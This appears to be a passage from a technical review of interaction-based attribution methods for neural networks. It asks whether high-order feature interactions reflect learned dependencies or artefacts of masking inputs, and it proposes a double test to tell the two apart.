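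Suppose masking any one word of a 100-word text lowers the score by 10, and masking more words has no further effect. Like the mask reactions described earlier, this gives every pair of words the same interaction at the highest context order, here 10. With random masks, practically every copy loses the same 10 points. A surrogate, the simplified model that SPEX or ProxySPEX fits to the scores, absorbs this drop into its constant term, and R² does not change. The surrogate would also miss a genuine effect that requires the whole text, so R² on random masks can't show whether high-order interactions are genuine or just reactions to masking.

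A surrogate can still make predictions for the intact input by extrapolating. If its terms involve at most five features each, the formula linking dividends to context order m makes each pair's interaction a cubic polynomial in m. The data mostly come from contexts of about 40 to 58 features, so the cubic has to be extended to 98 and cannot capture a sudden change in the last few orders.

Kang et al. and Butler et al. do run one test that starts from the intact input. They remove the few features that the surrogate predicts will have the largest combined effect, and measure how much the network's output changes. For long inputs, removing the features chosen by SPEX or ProxySPEX usually changed the output more than removing those chosen by single-feature methods. The surrogates are therefore still informative outside the range of masks they were trained on. However, as with group ablation,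 the output can change a lot even if the removed features do not interact.

Other sampling schemes cover this region better. Thies and colleagues' scheme draws the number of kept features first, so the chance of removing at most five out of 100 is 6 in 101. Pairs at the highest context order need no surrogate. Scoring the intact input, the 100 copies with one feature masked and the 4,950 copies with two masked gives the interaction of every pair exactly. This takes 5,051 calls, about a sixth of what SPEX uses at this length. For 1,000 features the total rises to 500,501 calls, but measuring one particular pair still takes only four.

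## Evidence that high-order interactions are specific to an input

If high-order interactions came only from the masks, they should change little when a network has to learn something different. Several experiments test this by keeping the masking method fixed and changing the training images, the labels or the training procedure. Some measure context order (the number of other features kept while a pair interacts), and others measure set order (the number of features in the interaction itself).

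### Whole heads and wrong labels

Cheng and colleagues pasted bird heads onto small photographs from the Tiny ImageNet dataset and measured context order in ResNets trained on two tasks. Some networks were trained to tell whole heads from partial heads, and others to tell images with a head from images without one. A beak or an eye is enough to detect a head, but not to tell whether it is whole. The networks trained on whole and partial heads had a larger share of their interaction strength at high context orders, and repeated training runs gave very similar results.

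A rule that requires all parts to be present would produce this. Suppose a head covers 10 of 100 patches and the output rises by 1 only when all ten are visible. Two head patches then interact only if the context contains the other eight. A random context of 90 patches contains all eight 49% of the time, but a random context of 49 patches does only 0.3% of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that interactions at high context orders can reflect a rule the network has learned, because a general reaction to masks would have appeared in both groups of networks. However, one group had learned from images of partial heads that missing pieces change the answer, and masked heads resembled those images. Most networks get no such training. The rule is also the same for every image with a head, so it isn't specific to one input.

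Another experiment comes closer to testing a single input. Cheng and colleagues added faint noise to between 50 and 300 Tiny ImageNet images, gave them random labels, and trained a ResNet-18 on these outliers together with the normal images. They did the same with 30 to 90 images from Caltech 101. No general rule predicts a random label, so the network has to memorise each outlier. Above a context order of 0.8n, the average interaction was higher for outliers than for normal images, and a larger share of the outliers' interaction strength was positive.

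The average interaction is the second difference of the curve of average score against the number of masked patches, so it depends only on that curve. Suppose a normal image scores 6 when intact, 5 on average with one patch masked and 4 with two, while a mislabelled image scores 6, 0 and −1. Their average interactions at the highest order are 6 − 2 × 5 + 4 = 0 and 6 − 2 × 0 − 1 = 5. So the finding means that the score for a memorised label drops steeply with the first few masks and then levels off.

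Both readings can explain this difference. A network that has memorised the label of one exact image depends on the whole image, but for the same reason any mask may break the match, whatever it covers. Masking can therefore produce the difference, but only if the network reacts more strongly to masks on memorised images than on others. The noise also complicates the comparison, because only the outliers had it and the network may have used it to recognise them.

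In ordinary ImageNet photographs, Cheng and colleagues found strong interactions at context order 0.9n for hourglasses, irons and a duck on open water, and weak ones for mountain bikes and stone walls. They argue that the network needs the water to recognise the duck. This is plausible, but grey or black masking squares also stand out more on smooth water than on a stone wall, so we would expect a similar pattern from removal artefacts.

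### A U-shaped curve that random numbers also produce

Deng and colleagues also use context order. For each order m, they average the absolute value of I^(m)(i, j) over pairs and inputs, then divide by the mean over all orders to get J^(m). J^(m) was typically high for orders below about 0.1n and above about 0.9n, and low in between. They found this U-shape in convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks for 3D shapes, language models such as BERT, and simple networks for tabular data. It was present by the tenth pass through the training data and remained until training ended. They conclude that networks learn local and global patterns easily but have difficulty with those in between.

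Random numbers produce a U-shape too. Suppose every score v(S) is an independent random number with variance σ², which gives each mixed difference a standard deviation of 2σ. For a fixed pair, no two contexts share a score, so their mixed differences are independent. The average over all C(n − 2, m) contexts therefore has a standard deviation of

2σ / √C(n − 2, m).

Random values average out in the middle of the scale, where there are many contexts, but not at either end, where there is only one. The table shows the result for ten features if the scores are normally distributed.

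| Context order | Number of contexts | Strength relative to the ends | J^(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.59 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 2 and 6 | 28 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 3 and 5 | 56 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The ends are √70 (about 8.4) times as strong as the middle, even though there is no network and nothing to learn. In their main paper, Deng and colleagues compare the measured curves with a theoretical prediction but not with random scores like these.

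This control matters most for inputs with few features, such as small tables, where researchers can average over every context. If they could do this for an image with 100 patches, random scores would make the ends of the curve about 10^14 times as strong as the middle, far more extreme than any real curve. Researchers have to sample contexts for such images, and if they sample the same number at each order, random scores give a nearly flat curve with a spike at each end. Independent random scores therefore don't explain a broad U-shape in large photographs.

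Cancellation may still explain part of the low strength at middle orders. The strength at any order is the average size of the individual mixed differences multiplied by the fraction that remains after positive and negative differences cancel. Cheng and colleagues call this fraction disentanglement. In ResNets with standard filters, they found that it was lower at middle orders than at low ones. Two patches may therefore interact strongly in half-visible images, but positively in some and negatively in others. J^(m) can be low because of this cancellation or because the network hardly combines the patches.

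The training task also affects the curve. Cheng and colleagues merged images from pairs and triples of 11 texture categories to create datasets with 66 and 231 categories. ResNets trained on more categories had weaker middle-order interactions relative to the other orders. The random control depends only on the number of features and contexts, so it can't explain this difference.

Artefacts of removing parts of the input can explain both ends of the U-shaped curve. At the highest orders, if the network's reaction to masks levels off after the first few, every pair shows an interaction. At the lowest orders, the network scores images in which almost everything has been replaced.

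### The proposed explanation

Deng and colleagues attribute the U-shape to learning. They split each update of the network's weights into parts that belong to different context orders, and prove that the strength of each part is proportional to

(n − 1 − m) / √C(n − 2, m).

The square root comes from the same calculation as in the random control, applied to gradients instead of random scores. The proof assumes that the gradients of the mixed differences are zero on average, and the formula treats gradients from different contexts as independent, so their average shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts.

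In real networks, contexts that share most of their patches probably have similar gradients. With the actual number of features, the formula predicts a dip that is far too deep, so Deng and colleagues use a much smaller number, n′, instead. They justify this by arguing that networks learn highly redundant features. The resulting curve matches the measurements closely, but this is weak evidence for the theory because the choice of n′ controls the depth of the dip.

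The factor n − 1 − m comes from splitting the output into effects that start from the fully masked input. Splitting it into effects that start from the intact input is equally exact but gives the factor m + 1. With n′ = 10, the first split makes the learning signal nine times as strong at the lowest order as at the highest, and the second reverses that ratio. The weight update is the same in both cases, so the theorem can't establish whether a network learns low-order or high-order interactions more easily.

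### Training networks for chosen orders

Deng and colleagues also designed training losses that strengthen or weaken chosen context orders. The losses use the difference

Δu = average of v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁),

where S₁ is a random part of S₂, and the two sets contain r₁n and r₂n features. One loss trains the network to classify images from Δu alone. The other trains it to make Δu uninformative about the class.

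They used these losses to train "low-order" and "high-order" networks and compared them with normal ones. The table shows results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, and an eight-layer network (MLP-8) on census data. The gap is the test loss minus the training loss, and adversarial accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered to fool the network.

| Network | AlexNet: training loss | AlexNet: gap | VGG-16: training loss | VGG-16: gap | MLP-8: adversarial accuracy |
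|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.226 | 1.75 | 44.65% |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.006 | 2.98 | 39.33% |
| High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.011 | 3.35 | 2.02% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions help networks generalise and resist attacks, while high-order interactions help them fit the training data. The gaps and the adversarial accuracies are consistent with this. However, the high-order networks fitted the training data no better than the normal ones, and slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet.

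The losses also change how the networks respond to masks. For the low-order networks, r₁ is 0.7 and r₂ is 1. For Δu to be uninformative, the differences between class scores must keep, on average, 70% of their size when 30% of the image is masked. In effect, these networks are trained on masked images. Such training can reduce overfitting on its own, so the smaller gap may not result from the change in interactions.

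The high-order networks get nearly the opposite training, with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0.5 in the loss. (The printed formula would divide by zero here, so it needs a special form.) The aim is to stop half of the image from favouring any class. Deng and colleagues then tested the networks on images with random patches masked and on images with only the edges masked. The high-order networks recognised the edge-masked images much better, which Deng and colleagues take as evidence that these networks use global structure. But the training had discouraged confident answers on randomly masked images, so poor results on them are unsurprising.

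These experiments show that training can change interactions at chosen context orders. They do not distinguish between the two interpretations, because the losses also change how the network responds to masks.

### The sparsity theorem

The remaining studies use set order. In this literature, high-order interactions are mostly seen as rare or unreliable, and Ren and colleagues prove that under three conditions a network has only a small number of strong dividends. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all copies that keep m features. The conditions are:

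1. All dividends above some set order M are zero.
2. ū(m) never falls as m increases, so the average score does not decrease when more of the input is visible.
3. For every m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), for some positive constant p. The score therefore does not collapse when features are masked.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see from the total of all dividends of order k, written A^(k). A random copy with m features contains a given set of k features with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

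ū(m) = Σ A^(k) · C(m, k)/C(n, k), summed over k from 1 to M.

The conditions limit how quickly ū(m) can change, which limits the totals A^(k). Using these totals to bound the number of interactions also requires knowing how much the positive and negative dividends cancel. If a fraction η remains after cancellation, at most |A^(k)|/(τη) dividends of order k can be larger than a threshold τ.

The theorem can't show that high-order interactions are absent, because its first condition assumes their absence. Ren and colleagues support this assumption empirically, with the near-zero dividends they measured at high set orders. The theorem is also weakest where positive and negative dividends nearly cancel, because η is small there and the bound becomes very large.

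Their experiments used ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They set M = 9, which excludes only the set of all ten words from the 1,023 non-empty sets. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. On average, 29 to 51 dividends per sentence exceeded the threshold of 5% of the strongest one, while the theorem's upper bound was 184 to 293. Sentences that violated the second condition had more strong dividends, 43 to 80 on average, but still a small fraction of the total.

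All of this is compatible with the interactions being artefacts of feature removal. The second and third conditions describe only how scores change as features are masked, so the theorem applies whether the dividends come from the words or from the masks.

### Do interactions recur across inputs and networks?

An interaction that recurs in many inputs is unlikely to be random noise. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, looked for such interactions in networks for images, 3D shapes and tabular data. For each category, they listed the interactions that were most often strong. Lists of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong interactions in each input. They use set order, but do not separate these main results by order.

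They also compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. Between 50% and 95% of one network's strong interactions were also strong in the other, and this share was higher for the strongest interactions. Randomly chosen sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 5%.

The random comparison underestimates chance overlap if strong interactions mostly involve few features. Suppose each of two networks has 50 strong interactions among ten features. Two lists drawn at random from all 1,023 non-empty sets of features would overlap by 5% on average, but lists drawn at random from only the 175 sets with one to three features would overlap by 29%. The measured overlap is still above 29%, so the networks do seem to share interactions, but it exceeds chance by less than the 5% baseline suggests.

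A strong interaction also tended to have the same sign across different inputs of a category. On average, the more common sign accounted for more than 80% of cases. This share can't fall below 50%, and random signs would give an average of 69% for an interaction that is strong in only five inputs.

Finding the same interactions across images and networks is good evidence against noise, but not against artefacts of how parts of the input are removed. Li and Zhang used the same rule to replace removed parts throughout each dataset. If a network responds to that replacement in the same way in every image, the resulting interactions will recur across images with consistent signs. Other networks trained on the same images may also respond this way, as when ResNets classify images containing black squares as crossword puzzles.

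Li and Zhang's tests with damaged training data are more informative. When they randomised more labels or added more noise to the inputs, interactions recurred less often across inputs and had less consistent signs. In another test, they made all birds blue and all backgrounds red, so colour alone gave the answer. Interactions among several patches then made up a smaller share of the total. So the interactions depend at least partly on what the network learns. The removal-artefact reading can explain these results only if training also changes how the network reacts to masks.

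None of this supports the idea that interactions are specific to an input. If anything, the strong ones are common to many inputs.

### How interactions change during training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tracked the set order of interactions while networks learned to classify images, sentences and 3D shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions weakened and low-order ones strengthened. In the second phase, the networks gradually added interactions of higher orders. This phase began at about the time the gap between training and test loss started to widen, a sign of overfitting.

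The shape before training can be explained by the number of sets at each order. If all dividends are random and equally variable, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of sets of that order. With ten features, there are 10 sets of order one, 252 of order five and one of order ten. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation and prove the proportionality for normally distributed dividends. The later paper *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* develops a mathematical theory of both training phases and reports that it predicts the changes in real networks well.

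Zhang and colleagues measured generalisation by averaging the dividends of each order over a category's training images and over its test images, then comparing the two averages. The similarity fell steadily as order rose, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-order interactions generalise poorly.

But similarity would also fall if high-order dividends varied more from image to image. Errors in the scores have a larger effect on the dividends of large sets, so averages over a limited number of images agree less well, whether or not the images were used for training. Comparing two halves of the training set would show how much of the decline is unrelated to generalisation. On this scale, even unrelated random dividends have an expected similarity of about 0.17 if they are normally distributed.

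Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing images within the training set. Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 0.17% of the training images of digits and other objects. The networks used interactions of much higher set order for 100 mislabelled images than for 100 normal ones. This result agrees with the outlier experiment of Cheng and colleagues, although the two studies define order differently.

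The experiment also masked less than usual. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided the output of an early layer into 64 patches and treated ten of them as features, so they never set more than ten patches to zero. Heavy masking is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, the network's output could still be more sensitive to zeroing a patch when the image is mislabelled, whatever the patch contains, so the result could still be an artefact of removing patches.

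Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, proposing that the strength of generalisable interactions declines as order increases, while that of non-generalisable ones peaks at medium orders. (This is not the Cheng of the bird-head experiment.) In their experiments, the interactions that changed during overfitting also peaked in strength at medium orders.

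This peak is weak evidence that the network learned complex patterns. If further training changed each masked score by a small, independent random amount, the changes in the dividends would also peak in the middle.

### Fine-tuned language models

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on example answers. They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on data about emotions, law or general instructions. Using set order, they sorted the interactions into those that disappeared, those that stayed and those that emerged.

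Most of the removed interactions disappeared within the first 1,000 training steps. They were mostly high-order, and almost none appeared with the same sign in a second model. The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of them, weighted by strength, were shared with a second model. Later in training, many new high-order interactions appeared, but few were shared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning briefly removes noise and then mainly adds overfitted patterns.

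The sorting rule biases the results towards this conclusion. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every measurement. If it drops below once and returns, it counts as newly emerged. Dividends of large sets are the most sensitive to small changes in the scores, so they are more likely to cross the threshold repeatedly. Some of the "new" high-order interactions may therefore be old ones that fluctuated, and the preserved group will contain mostly low-order interactions even if fine-tuning affects all orders equally.

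The positive and negative effects of the removed interactions almost completely cancelled. The score of the intact prompt is the sum of all its interactions, so a group that adds up to zero contributes nothing to it, but the group can still change the scores of masked copies. For example, suppose the words a and b have a dividend of +2, and a, b and c together have one of −2. The two cancel when all three words are present. They affect the score only when a and b are visible and c is masked, which leaves the +2.

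So most of the removed high-order interactions seem to describe how the model behaves on incomplete prompts. The removal-artefact reading predicts this, but random errors would also cancel in this way, as would a genuine rule in which c switches off the effect of a and b.

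## Tests on networks whose interactions are known

For most networks, nobody knows which features the network combines, so there is no way to check whether a measured interaction is correct. Some researchers therefore plant a known rule in a network or its training data and check whether a method recovers it. In these tests, the choice of replacement often decided whether a method succeeded. Nearly all the tests scored only pairs of features, even when the planted rule involved more than two.

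### Where a known answer comes from

The simplest test applies the explanation method to a known formula instead of a trained network. Oh runs each synthetic test twice. The first run treats the true formula as the model, so any error must come from the explanation method. The second uses networks and other models fitted to noisy samples from the formula. This is more realistic, but if a fitted model hasn't learned the formula, a correct explanation of that model looks like a mistake. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, concludes that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only for hand-built models.

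Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) take a middle course in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They train small networks until the networks classify every training and test string correctly, and argue that only a network that follows the rules of the language can do so. They call these networks "grey boxes", in contrast to "glass boxes", which are built by hand and fully understood. The argument is convincing for intact strings, but perfect accuracy does not determine how the network handles a string with a blank, because the task contains no such strings.

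### Recovering matched brackets

Jumelet and Zuidema's main test uses strings of round and square brackets, such as "([])", which is well-formed, and "([)]", which is not. The networks learned to tell well-formed strings of up to 20 brackets from copies with one bracket changed. The known interactions are those between each bracket and its partner. For every bracket, they rank its interactions with all the others. The partner's average rank, scaled from 0 to 1, is 1 if the partner always comes first and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

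The table shows the results for an LSTM, a network that reads one symbol at a time. "Swapped" means that a removed round bracket becomes a square one and vice versa.

| Method | Zeros | Swapped | Separate donor for each bracket | One donor for all | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
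| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | – | – |

With zeros as the replacement, the Shapley interaction index was barely better than chance, although the network applied the bracket rule perfectly to intact strings. This is strong evidence that a poor replacement can hide interactions a network uses. The index may still accurately describe how the network reacts to zeros, but we can learn little about the rule from that reaction.

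The string "([])" shows why swapping works. The score is 1 if the string is well-formed and 0 otherwise. Swapping one bracket breaks its pair, and swapping its partner as well repairs it. In the otherwise intact string, the mixed difference is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for partners and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for any other two brackets. Averaged over all contexts, the Shapley interaction index is 4/3 for partners and 1/3 for other pairs, so each bracket has its largest interaction with its partner.

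Group ablation's perfect result is odd, because the printed formula should rank a bracket's partner last. Removing two matching brackets by group ablation leaves the string well-formed, so the drop is 0, while removing two other brackets gives a drop of 1. The ranking seems to have used the opposite sign.

The 0.989 for conditional sampling is also weak evidence that the index describes this particular network, because Frye and colleagues' work implies that all perfect networks get nearly the same interactions with this replacement. The result does show that the index can recover the grammar from the data.

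Using zeros as replacements gave similar results in two other languages, but the best replacement differed. In palindromes, each symbol in the first half has a counterpart in the second. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.472 with zeros, 0.933 with substitute symbols that kept the palindrome intact, and 1.000 with values from other well-formed strings. In the third language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 when the replacements came from well-formed strings and 0.31 when they came from corrupted ones.

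For Archipelago the order was reversed, with 0.24 for well-formed replacements and 1.00 for corrupted ones, probably because it subtracts the score of the replacement string. Adding two identical symbols gives 1 − 1 = 0 if that string is already well-formed and 1 − 0 = 1 if it is corrupted.

Jumelet and Zuidema tested only pairs and list this as a limitation. But the bracket rule contains very large interactions. With ten pairs of brackets and swapping as the replacement, a string is well-formed only if all ten pairs match, and the dividend of all 20 brackets is 2^10 = 1,024. The same networks could therefore be used to test high set orders.

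### The ranking changes on RoBERTa

Next, Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacts most with its grammatical parent, as identified by an automatic parser. In "I mixed the sugar", for example, the parent of "sugar" is "mixed".

Zeros had been the worst replacement for brackets but were now among the best. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.746 with zeros, 0.668 with the padding token, and 0.696 with words sampled jointly from other text. Group ablation had the highest score overall, 0.757 with the padding token, but scored only 0.491 with jointly sampled words.

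Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that zeros are a more neutral value for RoBERTa. They add that RoBERTa may simply rely less on the parse tree than expected, so a higher score need not mean a better explanation. Either way, success on a small network does not show that a replacement value will work on a large one. They call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem" and consider it unsolved. A failure on a small network is easier to interpret, because it proves that the method can go wrong even when the network is perfect.

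### Known structure in language, speech and images

A score above 0.5 on RoBERTa may partly reflect word distance. A word's parent is often its neighbour, so a method that gave high scores to all neighbouring words would also beat chance. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) found that interactions weaken with distance in GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and BERT, which fills in masked words, so they compared only word pairs that were equally far apart. Their measure is based on the Shapley–Taylor index but keeps only the size of an interaction, not its sign.

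With this control, they found that grammatically close words interacted more, especially in BERT. The published version, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), instead reports a consistent link in GPT-2 and results in both directions for BERT. The later version averaged over sampled contexts and cut sentences to 20 tokens instead of 50. The correlations for GPT-2 were also tiny, between −0.05 and −0.09. Because the conclusion changed with the details of the measurement, these results are weak evidence about how either model uses grammar.

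The results on idioms are more convincing. Words within a fixed expression interacted more than other words at the same distance. In the 2025 version, the effect was stronger for expressions like "close call", where the words lose their usual meaning, than for ones like "near miss", where they keep it. Singhvi and colleagues describe both kinds as common word sequences, so frequency alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A general reaction to the replacement probably doesn't explain it either.

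In the speech experiments, interactions were stronger where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet. This fits phonetics, because neighbouring consonants shape how a vowel sounds. But the 2024 version replaced sounds with silence, which changes a loud vowel more than a quiet consonant, so the replacement may account for some of the difference.

Singhvi and colleagues give an image example in which replacing pixels almost certainly created the interaction. A vision transformer correctly classifies a small picture of a skunk. Replacing either of two pixels alone changes the answer to "mouse", but replacing both restores "skunk". They suggest that a single dark pixel in the fur looks like an eye. If the score is 1 for "skunk" and 0 for "mouse", the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, the largest value possible on that scale. This occurs at the highest context order, where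 every other pixel is intact, so masking can create artefacts even when it covers very little of an image.

### What pair scores do to a three-way effect

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens when the true effect involves three features but the explanation lists only pairs. Its example is a three-way XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Removed inputs are set to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

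If any input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v(S) is ½ unless all three inputs are kept. The dividends of all single features and pairs are therefore zero. The dividend of the triple is 1 − ½ = +½ when the output is 1, and 0 − ½ = −½ when it is 0.

The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of this, +¼ or −¼. Researchers often interpret a positive score as synergy (features working together) and a negative one as redundancy. By that convention, all three pairs are synergistic at (1, 0, 0) and redundant at (1, 1, 0), although the rule is the same for both inputs.

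Indices such as Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero only if their maximum order is at least three. The triple itself then gets a score of ±½, so the theorem's claim that these indices erase the effect is true only of the pair scores. With a maximum order of two, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair ±1/6 and Faith-Shap gives it ±¼, so the maximum order matters more than the choice of index.

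The known answer also depends on what replaces the removed features. The XOR is purely third-order only when the replacements are random values. If they are zeros, then at (1, 1, 1) each single feature has a dividend of 1, each pair has −2 and the triple has 4.

### Splitting effects into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

As an alternative to pair scores, Aghilar and colleagues propose Stochastic Hi-Fi, which gives each feature three numbers. It measures how much adding the feature reduces the network's prediction error in different contexts:

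- The unique part is the smallest reduction in any context.
- The redundant part is the reduction when the feature is added to an empty context, minus the smallest reduction.
- The synergistic part is the largest reduction in any context, minus the reduction in the empty context.

In the three-way XOR, the expected squared error is ½ until all three inputs are present, and then 0. Adding a feature helps only when it completes the triple, so each feature's profile is 0, 0 and ½. This correctly identifies synergy, but features in a two-way XOR have the same profile, so it doesn't show how many other features each one needs. The method's separate scores for pairs don't distinguish the two cases either. They take the maximum over contexts, so each pair in the three-way XOR scores ½, the same as the pair in a two-way XOR.

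Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on XOR and report that their scores for a pair were up to 411 times as large as the pair's interaction index. By the theorem's values, the ratio for the Shapley interaction index should be 2 (½ divided by ¼). A ratio of 411 implies index values of about 0.001, probably because values of +¼ and −¼ cancelled when averaged over inputs. A larger score is also not necessarily more accurate.

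A second dataset is a better test. Its eight features include one that acts alone, a redundant pair, a synergistic pair and a synergistic triple. The table shows how closely the measured parts matched these planted roles.

| Part | Correlation for features | Correlation for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 0.98 | – |
| Synergistic | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Redundant | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The high correlation for synergistic pairs counts each pair within the triple as correct, so even this result does not show whether the method recognises a three-way interaction. The method may have done poorly on redundancy because the network contained none, even though the data did. When two features carry the same information, a network can learn to use only one of them.

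Aghilar and colleagues also treated ten of GPT-2's attention heads, which pass information between words, as features. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They scored all 1,024 combinations of heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average on other sentences. Several heads had almost no effect when restored alone but a large effect when restored with others. One raised the error by 0.05 when restored alone but had a synergistic part of 0.59.

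They had predicted that heads with the same role would mostly be redundant, and they report that this held. But in their measurements with ten heads, average synergy was higher than redundancy, at 0.27 versus 0.17 for heads that copy the correct name and 0.20 versus 0.04 for heads that suppress the wrong name. With 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher than synergy for both groups. So even the kind of interaction can depend on which other components a researcher includes.

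The last experiment used 880 chest X-rays and had no planted rule. The test replaced the patches each method ranked most important first and measured how fast the prediction fell, with lower scores being better. Stochastic Hi-Fi scored 0.269 and GradCAM, a common method for highlighting image regions, scored 0.332. But a random ranking of patches also beat GradCAM, with a score of 0.309. The network may be reacting to the pattern of replacements, as with the ResNet that classified scattered squares as a crossword puzzle. When the task was to point to the diseased area, a plain gradient succeeded in 43% of cases, Stochastic Hi-Fi in 29% and GradCAM in 27%.

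Aghilar and colleagues argue that unusual masked inputs are not a problem, because their method is meant to measure how the network responds to replacing features. That makes the estimate correct by definition, but it does not show that the response reveals anything about the intact input. They do recommend reporting how results change with the distribution of replacement values. On the dataset with eight features, changing the distribution shifted the redundant part by 0.18 and the synergistic part by 0.19 on average. The average shifts across all three synthetic datasets were about 0.10, but the XOR inputs are random bits, so random and resampled replacements are almost the same there.

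### Planted interactions of three or more features

Newer benchmarks often plant interactions among three or more features but score them as pairs. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026), which tests a method for selecting interactions, follows a convention that counts every pair within a higher-order term as correct. A method can therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing one three-way interaction from three separate pairs. Another test in the paper adds near-copies of two interacting features and counts any pair that includes a copy as false. The formula doesn't use the copies, but the network may have learned to, so some of these pairs may be real interactions in the network.

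*Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) also uses pairs of features, nine in total, to score a task with higher-order interactions. A network designed to multiply features recovered all nine pairs in every run, while three other models recovered a third of them. The multiplying network's prediction error was 42% lower than its closest competitor's. The other models may therefore never have learned the missing interactions. If so, the scoring method correctly left them out.

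Other tests plant interactions among three or more features but don't evaluate explanations of neural networks. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) plants a product of three features, but the model it explains is a random forest. *tensorFM* (2026) takes three features with 20 possible values each and gives every combination of values a random label. A harder version has four relevant features among 96 irrelevant ones. The paper measures only how well models predict the labels. The three-feature labels are also not purely third-order, because each pair of values occurs with only 20 values of the third feature. The share of positive labels for a pair therefore typically differs from one half by about 0.11, so a model that uses only pairs can beat chance.

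*Beyond Tokens* (2026) reports each order separately, using laboratory measurements of proteins as the known answer. It tests how well networks' internal representations predict the measured interactions, which it expresses as coefficients similar to the Fourier coefficients that SPEX estimates. The neural models clearly beat a linear one at orders one and two. At orders three and four, their results were weaker and varied more between runs, and a design meant to capture interactions gave no significant improvement. Either the networks had not learned the third- and fourth-order interactions, or those interactions were too weak to measure reliably.

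## Experiments that could separate the two readings

Suppose we cut a photograph of a bird into six patches and give it to two image classifiers. Network A outputs 1 if all six patches show their original content and 0 otherwise. Network B outputs 0 if the image contains any grey patch and 1 otherwise. If we mask patches with grey squares, both networks output 1 on the intact photograph and 0 on the 63 masked copies. For both, the dividend of the full set is 1 and all other dividends are 0. Every pair of patches also has an interaction of 1 at context order 4 and 0 at lower orders.

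The conditional-dependence reading is right about network A and the removal-artefact reading about network B. But every index, sparse fit and R² is computed only from these 64 outputs, which are the same for both networks, so distinguishing the networks requires testing them on inputs outside the 64.

### The double test

A grey mask does two things at once: it removes content and it adds grey. The double test does them separately.

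If we replace one patch with natural content unrelated to the answer, such as foliage from another photograph, A's output falls to 0 while B's stays at 1. If we then restore the photograph and add grey where it hides nothing, for example in a strip beside the picture, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

The same idea works for interactions. For a pair of patches with everything else intact, a researcher can compute three mixed differences:

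- I_grey, with grey squares over the two patches
- I_nat, with natural, irrelevant content over them
- I_sham, with both patches intact and two grey squares added where they hide nothing.

The last one is v(no squares) − v(first square) − v(second square) + v(both squares). The table adds a network C, which outputs 1 only if all six patches are original and there is no grey anywhere.

| Network | I_grey | I_nat | I_sham |
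|---|---|---|---|
| A: needs all six patches | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: fails if there is any grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the effects of losing content and reacting to grey add up, then I_grey = I_nat + I_sham, because the mixed difference of a sum is the sum of the mixed differences. This holds for A and B. In C, either cause alone produces the whole interaction, so I_nat + I_sham is 2 while I_grey is 1. The remainder, I_grey − I_nat − I_sham, is therefore also worth reporting.

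Both halves of the test have flaws. Foliage may itself suggest a bird, though averaging over many donor patches helps. A pasted patch has visible edges, which can be controlled for by replacing a patch with almost identical content, such as sky with other sky. This keeps the edges but removes little. Grey beside a picture may also affect a network differently from grey inside it. The skunk that became a "mouse" after one pixel changed suggests this, since the same dark pixel outside the animal would probably have done nothing. Jain and colleagues came close to the second half of the test when they blacked out the least salient patches first, but even those patches contain some information.

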